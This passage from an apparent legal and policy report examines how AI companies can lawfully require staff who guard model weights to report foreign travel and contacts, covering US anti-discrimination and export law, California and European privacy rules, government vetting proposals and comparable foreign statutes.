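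Section 1324b has a slightly wider exception, for citizenship discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires, or that the Attorney General finds essential for doing business with a government agency. A company whose defence contract limits certain work to citizens can rely on this exception. To defend the same restriction against a Title VII claim, it would also have to trace the requirement to a security programme under a statute or executive order. California's discrimination law has an exception for security regulations issued by the United States or the state. A board resolution, an insurer's condition or a voluntary standard such as the SL5 draft does not satisfy any of these exceptions.

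A genuine government requirement protects an employer only if the employer applies it evenly. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—Defense—Bona Fide Occupational Qualification*, a commentary for use with jury instructions, cites *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011). Raytheon dismissed an Iranian engineer because he failed to get a security clearance, but it kept non-Iranian engineers who also lacked one. The court let his discrimination claim go ahead. The same commentary notes that employers can never plead a job requirement as a defence to race discrimination. This matters because a rule aimed at China will probably draw race and national-origin claims together.

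Federal staff have a much weaker position. In a brief on two federal employees' cases, the EEOC accepted that under *Egan*, the Supreme Court's ruling on security clearances, they cannot raise discrimination as a defence when an agency removes them for lacking a clearance.

### Employers that misread export rules

Employers sometimes need a licence before they release controlled technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that the export rules contain no hiring requirements, though some employers have concluded that they may or must exclude foreigners from the job. Employers need no licence to release the technology to "U.S. persons", who include green card holders, refugees and people with asylum. A citizens-only job advertisement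 therefore excludes people who have the same access as citizens under the export rules.

General Motors reached a $365,000 settlement in April 2023 over how it tried to comply with export controls, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ warns employers not to discriminate*. The company had to stop requiring green card holders to present foreign passports as a condition of employment, according to the National Law Review.

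The law firm Clifford Chance limited a document-review project to US citizens with no second citizenship because it misread the arms-export rules. In 2018 it paid $132,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim. Enforcement varies with the administration. The department sued SpaceX in 2023 for turning away refugees and people with asylum, then dropped the case in 2025.

A reporting programme raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the security team will want to know which passport a traveller holds. The Justice Department advises employers to check status only for positions that involve controlled items, to explain why they are asking, and to keep the documents separate from Form I-9, which records permission to work. By analogy, the travel desk should ask travellers which country issued their passport when they book a trip, rather than look it up in their hiring files.

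### Neutral rules with uneven effects

Title VII also covers rules that are neutral on paper but disadvantage one group much more than others (disparate impact). The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but can still lose if the employee identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose that 80 of the illustrative company's 200 covered staff were born abroad, and that the company suspends weight access only for trips to countries on a list. Over a year, 12 of the 80 lose access at least once, against 3 of the other 120:

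12 ÷ 80 = 15%  
3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%

Staff born abroad are six times as likely to lose access, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in 100. The "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb, would not flag it. The rule compares the share of each group that keeps access, here 85 and 97.5 per cent, and a ratio below 80 per cent is a warning sign. The ratio here is 87 per cent. A company that relied on this rule alone would miss a disparity that a plaintiff's statistician would find.

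Suspending access for every trip, regardless of destination, narrows the gap in how often different groups of staff lose access, although those with family abroad may still travel more. It also makes it harder for a plaintiff to propose a less discriminatory alternative.

Federal agencies have lost interest in disparate-impact claims. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* describes a plan, projected to take effect in January 2027, to withdraw guidance that probably includes the four-fifths rule. In June 2026, Justice Department lawyers issued an opinion that treats background checks as presumptively job-related, though it does not bind courts. On 28 October the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its guidance on criminal records, but Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026)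 stresses that private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. California law also recognises such claims.

None of this loosens the ban on intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *EEOC Pulls Criminal History Guidance; But Employers Must Not Overcorrect* reports that EEOC chair Andrea Lucas said Title VII still forbids "employment requirements that are proxies for intentional discrimination". A country list that names only one country could easily be seen as such a proxy.

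### Background checks in California

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must first tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover and get her written authorisation. She can also ask for a copy of the report.

Just Security cites Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation concerned with economic espionage. He told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A recruit working for a foreign service would learn from her copy of the assessment which of her contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed.

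The objection is reasonable for routine outside checks on every applicant, but it does not apply to travel and contact reporting, because the employee supplies that information herself and no outside firm writes a report. The disclosure duties also do not apply when an employer seeks a report because it suspects the person of misconduct. That exception covers an engineer whose account copied weights overnight, but not one who merely has a brother in Shenzhen.

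A company can do some checks in-house, but it must generally still give the person a copy of any court, arrest or similar public records it gathers about her. Someone who sues individually over faulty paperwork can recover at least $10,000, so if all 200 covered staff sued successfully over one faulty form, the company would owe at least $2 million.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act adds notice and permission rules for reports from outside firms. It lets federal agencies, but not companies, delay telling someone about a report during a national-security investigation.

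### What employees can see and correct

Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees of larger businesses the same rights over their data as customers. When the company collects information, it must tell employees what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. It may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Employees can ask to see their data, correct it and, with exceptions that include security, have it deleted. Citizenship, immigration status, ethnic origin and sexual orientation count as sensitive data, and a contact register is likely to contain several of these.

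The right of access covers conclusions the company has drawn about a person, so an employee may one day read an analyst's note that says "evasive about cousin." The company can withhold details whose disclosure would harm someone else's rights, such as the name of a colleague who reported her. If a contact she declared lives in California, he also has rights over his own entry.

State rules due to apply from January 2027 cover software that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as suspension and dismissal. Staff will be entitled to notice and an explanation. A company avoids most of these requirements if a person makes each decision and does more than approve the software's recommendations.

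California's constitution also gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against private employers. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the employer's reasons for it. A firm can easily defend asking custodians of model weights about their upcoming travel, but it needs a much better reason to ask about their sexual relationships.

### Life outside work

New York's Labor Law forbids employers to punish staff for lawful recreational or political activities outside working hours, off the premises and without company equipment. It makes an exception for activities that create a material conflict of interest related to the employer's trade secrets or other proprietary information. California also has a provision on lawful off-duty conduct, but its courts have read it as a way to enforce existing rights, not as a new right to do anything lawful. Other California laws protect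 political activity.

Neither state forbids an employer from asking employees about their vacations. The legal risk begins when the employer punishes someone for taking one. A company can more easily defend disciplining an engineer for hiding a trip than for taking one that she reported but her manager disliked.

The company also can't ask staff to open their personal social media accounts so that it can look for foreign contacts. California bars employers from requesting this unless they are investigating suspected misconduct and reasonably believe the content is relevant.

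### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie-detector test, including voice-stress analysis. Government employers are exempt, and federal agencies may test staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors. This exemption doesn't allow the contractors to start their own polygraph programmes.

A private employer can request a polygraph only while it investigates a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to what was lost, and the company must reasonably suspect her and explain why in writing at least 48 hours before the test. It can't dismiss her over the result, or over a refusal, without other evidence. California also forbids employers to demand a test as a condition of employment. A company therefore can't use polygraphs to screen custodians routinely,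 and even after a theft it would learn more from its access logs.

### Talk among employees

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors or managers. The act protects engineers who write a joint letter against the travel form or discuss whether it is too intrusive. The company can forbid them to reveal how an alarm works, but a rule against "discussing security procedures" would also cover their complaints about the form.

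Without an exemption for union contacts, an engineer who speaks to an organiser from an international union federation based in Switzerland might have to report the contact. An employer that demanded the names of union contacts would probably break the law, whatever its purpose. The National Labor Relations Board has changed its standard for judging workplace rules several times as its membership has changed, so a company should write the exemption into the form and not rely on the current standard.

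### Staff in London, Paris and Zurich

Under European data-protection law, by contrast, an employer needs a lawful basis before it records anything about a person and must be able to show that each item is necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in Paris, and Britain has kept its own version. Switzerland has a separate law, and its Code of Obligations limits employers to data that concerns a person's suitability for the job or is needed to perform the employment contract.

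Consent is a weak legal basis for these rules under the GDPR, even though covered staff sign an access agreement anyway. Consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse her employer. She can also withdraw it at any time. A custodian could agree to the rules in March and withdraw in May, leaving the company with no basis for asking about her June holiday. A signed consent therefore carries very little weight in Paris, although a company in California needs one before it orders an outside background check.

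"Legitimate interests" is a better basis. The company has to identify a real interest, show that it can't reasonably protect that interest with less data, and weigh the interest against the employee's privacy. Protecting model weights easily passes the first step. For the second, the company can argue that it needs a custodian's travel dates because it suspends her access on those dates. It would struggle to justify collecting the same dates from a salesman in the Paris office who has no access to the weights.

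Relationships are harder to record lawfully because the GDPR gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, politics, religion, health, union membership and sexual orientation. An employer can't process such data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. In a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of private interests (C-184/20, 2022), the EU's highest court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing sensitive data. A company's contact register may contain the same kind of names, although it isn't published. The company should therefore offer a broad category such as "close personal tie" and leave out any box for describing the relationship.

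The foreign contact also has rights under the GDPR, which ordinarily requires a company that obtains someone's details from another person to tell him within a month. The company can skip the notice if sending it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of collecting the details, and it should record its reasons. Telling an engineer's former boyfriend in Lyon that an American security team has a file on him would probably make staff less willing to declare other contacts.

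Before launch, the company should complete a written impact assessment and arrange a lawful way to send the reports to California. In France it must also inform and consult the staff committee about monitoring. French law also bars restrictions on personal freedom that the job doesn't justify or that are disproportionate to their aim. A company that needs reports from only three people in Zurich might find it simpler not to give that office access to the weights.

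### Questions that remain open

The limits on polygraphs, the wording of the American security exceptions and the weakness of employee consent in Europe are settled. Several questions about reporting programmes are not:

- **Is a duty to report harmful enough to sue over?** *Muldrow* concerned a transfer. Filling in a ten-minute form may be too slight a change to a job, but a month without weight access could leave an engineer with nothing useful to do.
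- **What proves business necessity?** A company can show that stolen weights would be ruinous. It will find it harder to show that travel notices prevent theft, and a court might ask for evidence of that.
- **Does a visit to family count as recreation in New York?** A beach holiday probably does. Two weeks at a sick father's bedside may not, which would leave the more sympathetic traveller with less protection.
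- **Can a company in London invoke national security by itself?** Britain's Equality Act excuses anything that "a person" proportionately does to safeguard national security. Unlike the American exceptions, it doesn't mention a government requirement. A recent data-protection reform also lets organisations rely on national security or crime prevention without the usual weighing of interests. Neither provision was written with AI companies in mind, and either could turn out to be narrower than it looks.
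- **Does the EU's AI Act supply a lawful basis?** It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. That duty is probably too general to justify recording an engineer's friendships.

### Three clauses and how to redraft them

**"Staff must report all foreign travel."** This clause is fairly safe in the United States, because it applies to every country and punishes nobody for going. Its weakness is breadth. It covers people with no access to the weights, which a European regulator would question, and it may lead staff to disclose a fertility clinic in Spain or a pilgrimage. A better version limits both the people and the details:

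> Covered staff tell the security team before any trip outside their country of residence, giving the countries, the dates and someone we can call. They need not give a reason. We suspend weight access for every traveller, and after six months we keep only the country and month. If we need to know more about a trip, we will explain why.

**"Staff must report contacts with Chinese nationals."** This is the most dangerous of the three. The company would argue that the clause applies equally to all employees and turns on citizenship, which Title VII doesn't cover. Against that, staff with Chinese families would file most of the reports, and the EEOC treats discrimination over a spouse's origin as unlawful. No American security exception covers a rule that the company chose for itself. In London, where the law on race discrimination expressly covers nationality, the company would be left hoping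 that the national-security exception applied. Whether the bare duty to report is enough for an American claim remains open, but the first suspension based on such a report would give the employee a much stronger case. The company should replace nationality with conduct and leverage:

> Report anyone, of any nationality, who seeks non-public information or access from you, or pressures you to provide it. Declare a continuing relationship with someone who lives abroad or works for a foreign government if affection, money, obligation or private information could be used to influence you. Do not report contacts with a union, a lawyer or a regulator.

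Staff born abroad will still make more declarations than their colleagues. The company should therefore write down why it needs each part of the rule, and check each year whether declarations lead to restrictions more often for one group than for another.

**"Staff must seek approval for private trips."** No general American law forbids this clause, but every refusal creates a possible claim. Refusing a holiday could breach New York's off-duty law unless the conflict-of-interest exception applies. If an engineer is entitled to family leave to care for her mother in Taipei, a refusal may unlawfully interfere with it. An employee who wants to make the pilgrimage to Mecca can ask for a religious accommodation, which the company must grant unless the burden on its business would be substantial. And if the refusals mostly concern trips to two or three countries, they will look like national-origin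 discrimination. In France, the company would have to explain why suspending access was not enough, and it is hard to think of a good answer. The redraft separates the trip from the access:

> The decision to travel is yours, but we may suspend your access to the weights while you are away. If we do, we will restore it within three working days of your return interview or give you written reasons for the delay.

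A company can discipline an engineer who travels abroad without giving the notice its rules require. The penalty should be the same whichever country she visited.

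## What changes when government assists or compels the firm

A government can search classified records for an engineer's foreign contacts and stop her from boarding a plane, which a private company can't do. Short of those measures, it can advise the company, help vet its staff, attach conditions to contracts or export licences, or impose duties by statute. In June 2026 the US government offered AI companies help with vetting, and a week later it cut off one company's foreign employees from that company's best models.

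### Advice and threat briefings

The mildest form of government help is advice. PYMNTS describes a bill from Senator Todd Young that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) identify weaknesses peculiar to advanced AI and its supply chain. In the House, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon write guidance for its AI contractors on vetting, monitoring and espionage. The guidance would identify the jobs that need more protection, but the amendment expressly leaves contractors free to ignore it.

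Good government advice would still help, because an agency might know that a particular conference host works for an intelligence service. A company that rates destinations from public sources can't know this. But agencies can give classified briefings only to people with clearances, and the engineer who is about to meet the host probably has none. She needs an unclassified warning before her flight, even if it only advises her to decline the invitation.

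The company also needs someone who can judge what the agency tells it. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that AI companies are hiring former intelligence officers, mostly at $200,000 to $500,000 a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised security jobs of this kind. A smaller developer may struggle to compete for these candidates.

### Help with vetting

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

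The agencies had 120 days, which ran out on 3 October. The partnerships "may" include vetting but don't have to, so the agencies could have met the deadline without offering any. No agency appears to have announced a vetting service for AI companies since. The memorandum gives the agencies no new legal powers, so any service must comply with existing law on what they may do with personal records.

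Ordinary security clearances would not solve the problem, because a company can request them only if it has a government sponsor and its staff need classified information for their work. Having valuable files of its own is not enough. Non-citizens can't get clearances, only a limited authorisation that the government rarely grants. In the earlier examples, 80 of the illustrative company's 200 covered staff are not citizens, so clearances would leave out two-fifths of the people the company most wants to check.

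In a lighter service, the engineer could consent to a check, and the company would send her details to an agency, which would search its records and reply. Just Security suggests that the government keep any sensitive counterintelligence information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect the agency's sources and ease the problem that California law can entitle a candidate to a copy of an outside investigator's report.

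But a recommendation without reasons is hard to challenge. Suppose an agency advises the illustrative company to withdraw Mira's access and doesn't say why. The agency may have confused her cousin with someone of the same name. Mira could correct such a mistake in five minutes if asked, but neither she nor the company would know it had been made.

The Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defence contractor, lost his clearance and then his job, partly because of statements from informants he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Pentagon to use this procedure. Contractor staff now get written reasons and can ask for a hearing. An informal vetting service could deprive AI engineers of their work without giving them written reasons or the chance to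 ask for a hearing.

A recommendation may not protect the company in court either. The security exception in Title VII covers only what the government requires, not advice that a company can decline. If the company follows the advice and the engineer shows that her national origin was the real reason, the company would have to defend a decision it can't explain.

A company should agree on terms with the agency before sending it any names. The agency should say whether it found a match, how confident it is, and whether the company may ask the employee about it. An official who was not involved in the original check should review disputed results within a fixed time. If the agency refuses these terms, the company can still treat a match as a reason to look more closely at an employee, but not as sufficient grounds to remove her.

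### Overriding state law

Just Security also proposes that Congress override California's disclosure rules and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The override would cover only the procedures that hinder vetting.

The case for a single federal rule is reasonable. States wrote the existing rules for ordinary jobs, where an applicant may lose a position because an investigator mixed up two people's records. A copy of the report lets her correct the mistake, but it can also tip off an applicant who works for a foreign intelligence service. A federal rule would also spare companies from following a different procedure in each state.

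However, an innocent applicant needs to see mistakes in a counterintelligence report at least as much as mistakes in a credit report. If an override denied her a copy, Congress would need to provide a substitute, such as a summary of the concerns or an independent person who can read the full file. Congress would also have to define "sensitive AI roles" narrowly. If the definition covered everyone who uses an unreleased model, a company could secretly vet most of its researchers.

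The override would do little for travel and contact reporting, because California's rules on outside investigators already don't apply to it. A company that wants only notice of trips and a declaration of close foreign ties can require them without new legislation from Congress.

### Conditions in contracts

The government can also require security measures from companies that want its business. The rules for cleared contractors work this way, but they apply only to classified work. An AI company with a classified Pentagon project must report the trips of the cleared staff on it, but not those of an uncleared storage engineer who looks after the commercial model's weights.

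A Senate bill would close part of this gap. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its combination of reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) sets out the main terms:

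- The bill covers companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.
- They would report their measures on vetting, insider threats, access controls and theft of weights when they bid, and recertify at least every 90 days.
- They would report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage affecting their models.
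- They would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

As summarised there, the bill requires companies to report what measures they have but does not prescribe a travel or contact rule. A company without such a rule could presumably report that it has none, and the Pentagon could then decide whether to buy from it.

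The 72-hour deadline could matter more to individual employees. In the earlier example, an official threatened Mira's parents, and the company gave her a few days to decide with her lawyer whether to approach the FBI. If the threat counted as an acute risk, the company would have to report it within three days whatever she decided, and members of Congress might hear of it the following week. The Pentagon's regulations should let a company leave out the employee's name at first, because employees may not report threats to their families if they expect Congress to hear about them.

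Contract conditions also miss companies that don't sell to the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of agreements with eight companies in May, during a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The bill might not cover Anthropic, depending on its other contracts and bids, even though its weights would be just as attractive to thieves.

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. Fox describes Banks promoting a similar reporting duty as part of the annual defence bill and says he is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals in American AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that their approach to AI is still unclear. It also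 describes a push for stricter chip export controls in the defence bill, after reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

A stricter bill, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on 10 November and would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. None of the provisions the article reports cover employee vetting.

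### The licence letter of 12 June

The US government has already used export controls to cut off access to AI models at short notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a Commerce Department directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

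The dispute was about the models' safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had warned officials about a way to bypass them, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only abilities that other public models already had. Neither account mentions a suspected employee.

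The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but the requirement for Fable 5 stayed in force. A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the change. Anthropic's foreign staff were therefore under the licence requirement for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

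The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to tell a particular company that it needs a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised for years that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred.

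Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Because the controls were lifted, the court may never decide that question, and Just Security warns that the government could take similar action against any company's future models.

A security team would worry that such an order fits the risk from insiders badly. A Canadian custodian who had declared every foreign tie would lose access that evening, while an American who had hidden several would keep it. The team would also lose people it needs. If 15 of the illustrative company's 40 custodians were foreign nationals, the remaining 25 could run most operations. But if the only two engineers who can restore the backups were among the 15, a disk failure that week could cause a serious loss.

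The company can prepare for a nationality-based order by making sure that at least two people who are unlikely to fall under it can perform each essential task. This requires a list of who would be affected, which an employment lawyer can keep separate from the travel and contact files and open only for planning or a legal order. Without a list, the company may have to ask hundreds of people about their citizenship in an hour and a half, or suspend everyone whose status it can't confirm.

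### How deemed exports work

Export controls on staff ordinarily work more slowly and with more warning. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, US law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Sharing a file, showing a screen or explaining the technology at a whiteboard can all count.

The company first classifies the technology, because most technology needs no licence for most countries and published research is generally outside the rules. It then checks whether the employee is a foreign person. US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not. For anyone else, the company checks whether the technology needs a licence for that person's country. The Commerce Department's rules go by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Iran who later became Canadian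 counts as Canadian. If a licence is required, the company looks for an exception or applies for the licence.

According to Just Security, each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will be diverted. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some technology is exempt for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

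Export rules are a poor substitute for a contact rule. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes a campaign group's call for federal scrutiny of foreign staff after the October arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. The same article says he is a lawful permanent resident, so export rules would have treated him like an American citizen. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications, according to The Straits Times.

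It is also unclear how much the rules cover at AI companies. A January 2025 regulation would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Just Security argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology even if the model itself is unrestricted. For example, an engineer testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive controlled information.

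### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have managed this problem for decades with technology control plans, which document who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans.

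A chip maker can log who opened a design file, but an AI company's plan would need a different kind of record, because the model may produce sensitive material on request that wasn't in any file beforehand. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

The main attraction is that a plan confines the disruption to a few jobs. Suppose 30 of the illustrative company's 80 non-citizens hold green cards, which leaves 50 foreign persons among the covered staff. Suppose also that weapons-related tests produce controlled information, that all 50 could in principle run them, and that a licence takes 60 days:

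50 people × 60 days = 3,000 days of restricted work  
12 people × 60 days = 720 days of restricted work

The second line applies if a plan limits the tests to staff who need them, 12 of whom are foreign persons. The other 38 continue their normal work and need no licence.

The plan can also include the travel rules. An engineer who flies abroad with controlled files on her laptop may be exporting them, whatever her nationality, so the company has a legal reason to ask all travellers what they are carrying. The loan laptop and the notice form already deal with this.

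The company should not rely on such a plan alone. The plan is built to comply with export law, which sorts people by citizenship and immigration status, and these are a poor guide to who might sell weights. Managers may also treat "foreign person" as meaning "risky" and stop assigning such people to interesting work. Full logs of staff conversations with a model would contain half-formed ideas, private questions and complaints about managers, so the company would need strict limits on who reads them. Other industries have long used such plans, but that doesn't show how many thefts the plans prevented.

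An AI company should still have a plan if its staff might handle controlled information. It can reduce these problems by applying the same access rules to everyone with a given job and considering nationality only to determine whether export law requires a licence for a particular person to access a particular technology.

### Duties set by statute

A statute can require employers to check or restrict staff even if the employers have no government contract. The closest American example is 10 CFR 73.56, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on access to nuclear power plants. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have laws aimed more directly at economic and technological secrets. The table gives the main terms of each.

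| Law | Who it covers | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear access rule, 10 CFR 73.56 | People with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas; people who could harm its safety or security electronically, even from elsewhere | The operator investigates and monitors them; they report arrests and other serious legal trouble | Loss of access for the individual; fines for the operator; prosecution for wilful violations |
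| Taiwan's Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area, Articles 9 and 91 | People who work on national core technologies with government commissions, subsidies or investment above a set level, and those who left such work within three years | Government permission before travelling to mainland China | A fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million |
| South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology | Companies and institutions that hold designated national core technologies | They control access to the technology, and get approval or notify the government before exporting it | Up to 10 million won for obstructing protective measures; at least three years in prison for illegally taking the technology abroad |
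| Japan's Act on the Protection and Utilization of Important Economic Security Information | Company staff who handle designated government information | They undergo a government assessment, with their consent | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ¥5 million, or both, for leaking the information |

The nuclear rule covers people based on what they could do to the plant, so it applies to a remote computer engineer as well as a guard at the gate. The illustrative company similarly covers anyone who can switch off an alarm. Under the nuclear rule, investigators check identity, employment, credit and character, and the operator gets the person's criminal history from the FBI. The person then has a psychological assessment. After that, supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying behaviour, and the operator updates the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

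Foreign nationals can qualify under the same rule, and someone the operator turns down can supply more information and get an impartial review. The rule gives a private employer several things that an AI company lacks, including FBI records and a clear legal duty to cite. But it imposes no general duty to report holidays abroad or foreign friendships. Congress would have to decide whether access to model weights justified adding such a duty.

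Taiwan requires engineers who work on a listed technology with enough public money to apply for permission before visiting the mainland, even to see relatives. The requirement continues for three years after they leave that work. This provision doesn't cover people who do identical work with only private money. Public funding is a sensible test if the state is protecting its own investment, but it would be a strange way to decide who is covered when the aim is to protect model weights, since private investors paid for most frontier models and the damage from a theft doesn't depend on who paid.

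South Korea puts the everyday duties on the company, which must set up protected areas, control who enters them, and make agreements with specialists on confidentiality and job changes. The prison term applies to those who take the technology abroad, not to those who forget to report a trip. A separate 2022 law on strategic industries lets a company that fears a leak ask the government for a designated specialist's border-crossing records, which would reveal a trip the specialist had hidden.

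Japan's law took effect in May 2025. It protects information that the government holds and shares with companies, so a developer's own weights aren't covered just because they are valuable. Its assessment of individuals includes criminal record, debts, drug and alcohol use, and links to activities that threaten important infrastructure. It also records the nationality of close family members and anyone who lives with the person. The result is normally valid for ten years.

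The most useful Japanese provision bars employers from using a vetting result, or a refusal to be vetted, for any purpose other than protecting the information. Any American vetting service should adopt the same limit, for the same reason that a company should withhold foreign-contact files from managers.

### Travel controls on China's AI staff

China uses both published legal powers and unpublished instructions. Its exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the departure might endanger national security or interests. Its secrecy law requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before going abroad. Neither law is specific to private AI companies.

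Press reports from early 2025 describe pressure on those companies too. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and, when they returned, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. Two weeks later, The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding passports.

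The legal powers are public, but the evidence for the instructions and the passport collection comes from those reports. The reports don't establish how many people the restrictions cover or what happens to someone who refuses. It is also uncertain whether DeepSeek's parent acted on an official order or on its own initiative, though the effect on an employee whose passport was collected would be much the same either way.

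The procedure in The Wall Street Journal's account looks much like one an American company might use, with notice before the trip and an interview afterwards. But an engineer at an American company can resign, and her employer can't prevent her from travelling. If the state sets the rule, resigning may not restore an engineer's freedom to travel.

### Choosing how much state involvement to accept

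The table compares the arrangements as they might apply to an American AI company.

| Arrangement | Gain in enforcement | Cost in liberty | Speed | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and briefings | None; the company may ignore them | Very small | Days, if the agency can declassify the warning | Little |
| Vetting help | Access to records that private firms can't search | Secret errors, unless staff can answer | Depends on the agency's backlog | Some candidates will refuse |
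| Contract conditions | Loss of government business | The government learns more about staff | Months to write the rules | Depends on what the contract requires |
| Export licences | Legal penalties for giving access without a licence | People lose work because of citizenship | Hours for an emergency order, weeks or months for a licence | Worst for foreign specialists |
| Statutory duties | Fines, and access to official records | Depends on the trigger and the right of appeal | Years to pass and to change | More predictable than sudden orders |
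| Travel control | The state can stop the trip | Separation from family; no escape by resigning | A permit for every trip | Severe |

Stronger government compulsion doesn't always protect the weights better. Suppose Mira wants to visit her parents again and the company suspends her access, as it did in June. A government travel ban would also protect her from being detained, pressured in person or questioned about training methods. It would not prevent an official from threatening her parents and making her watch by video call. The ban might also lead her to say nothing the next time her parents are in trouble.

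Thiergart and colleagues suggest a partnership with government. For the illustrative company, the most useful version would combine up-to-date warnings about particular hosts and front companies with voluntary record checks for the 40 custodians. The company could accept both now if an agency offers them on fair terms. A statute modelled on the nuclear rule would be stronger, because every developer would have to follow it and staff would have a right of review. It would also need regular updates, because a threshold that covers only the most dangerous models when Congress votes may cover freely downloadable ones two years later.

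## Evidence on benefits and costs

The best evidence for a reporting rule would be a theft that failed because someone had reported a trip or an approach. Cases in which a spy evaded a reporting duty would show where such rules fail, and comparing similar workforces with and without the rule would show how much difference it makes. Of these three kinds of evidence, cases of evasion are the best documented in public.

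Successful reports rarely become public. An engineer who reports a stranger's offer and never hears from him again doesn't appear in any court file, and the agency that investigates the stranger has good reason to keep the case secret.

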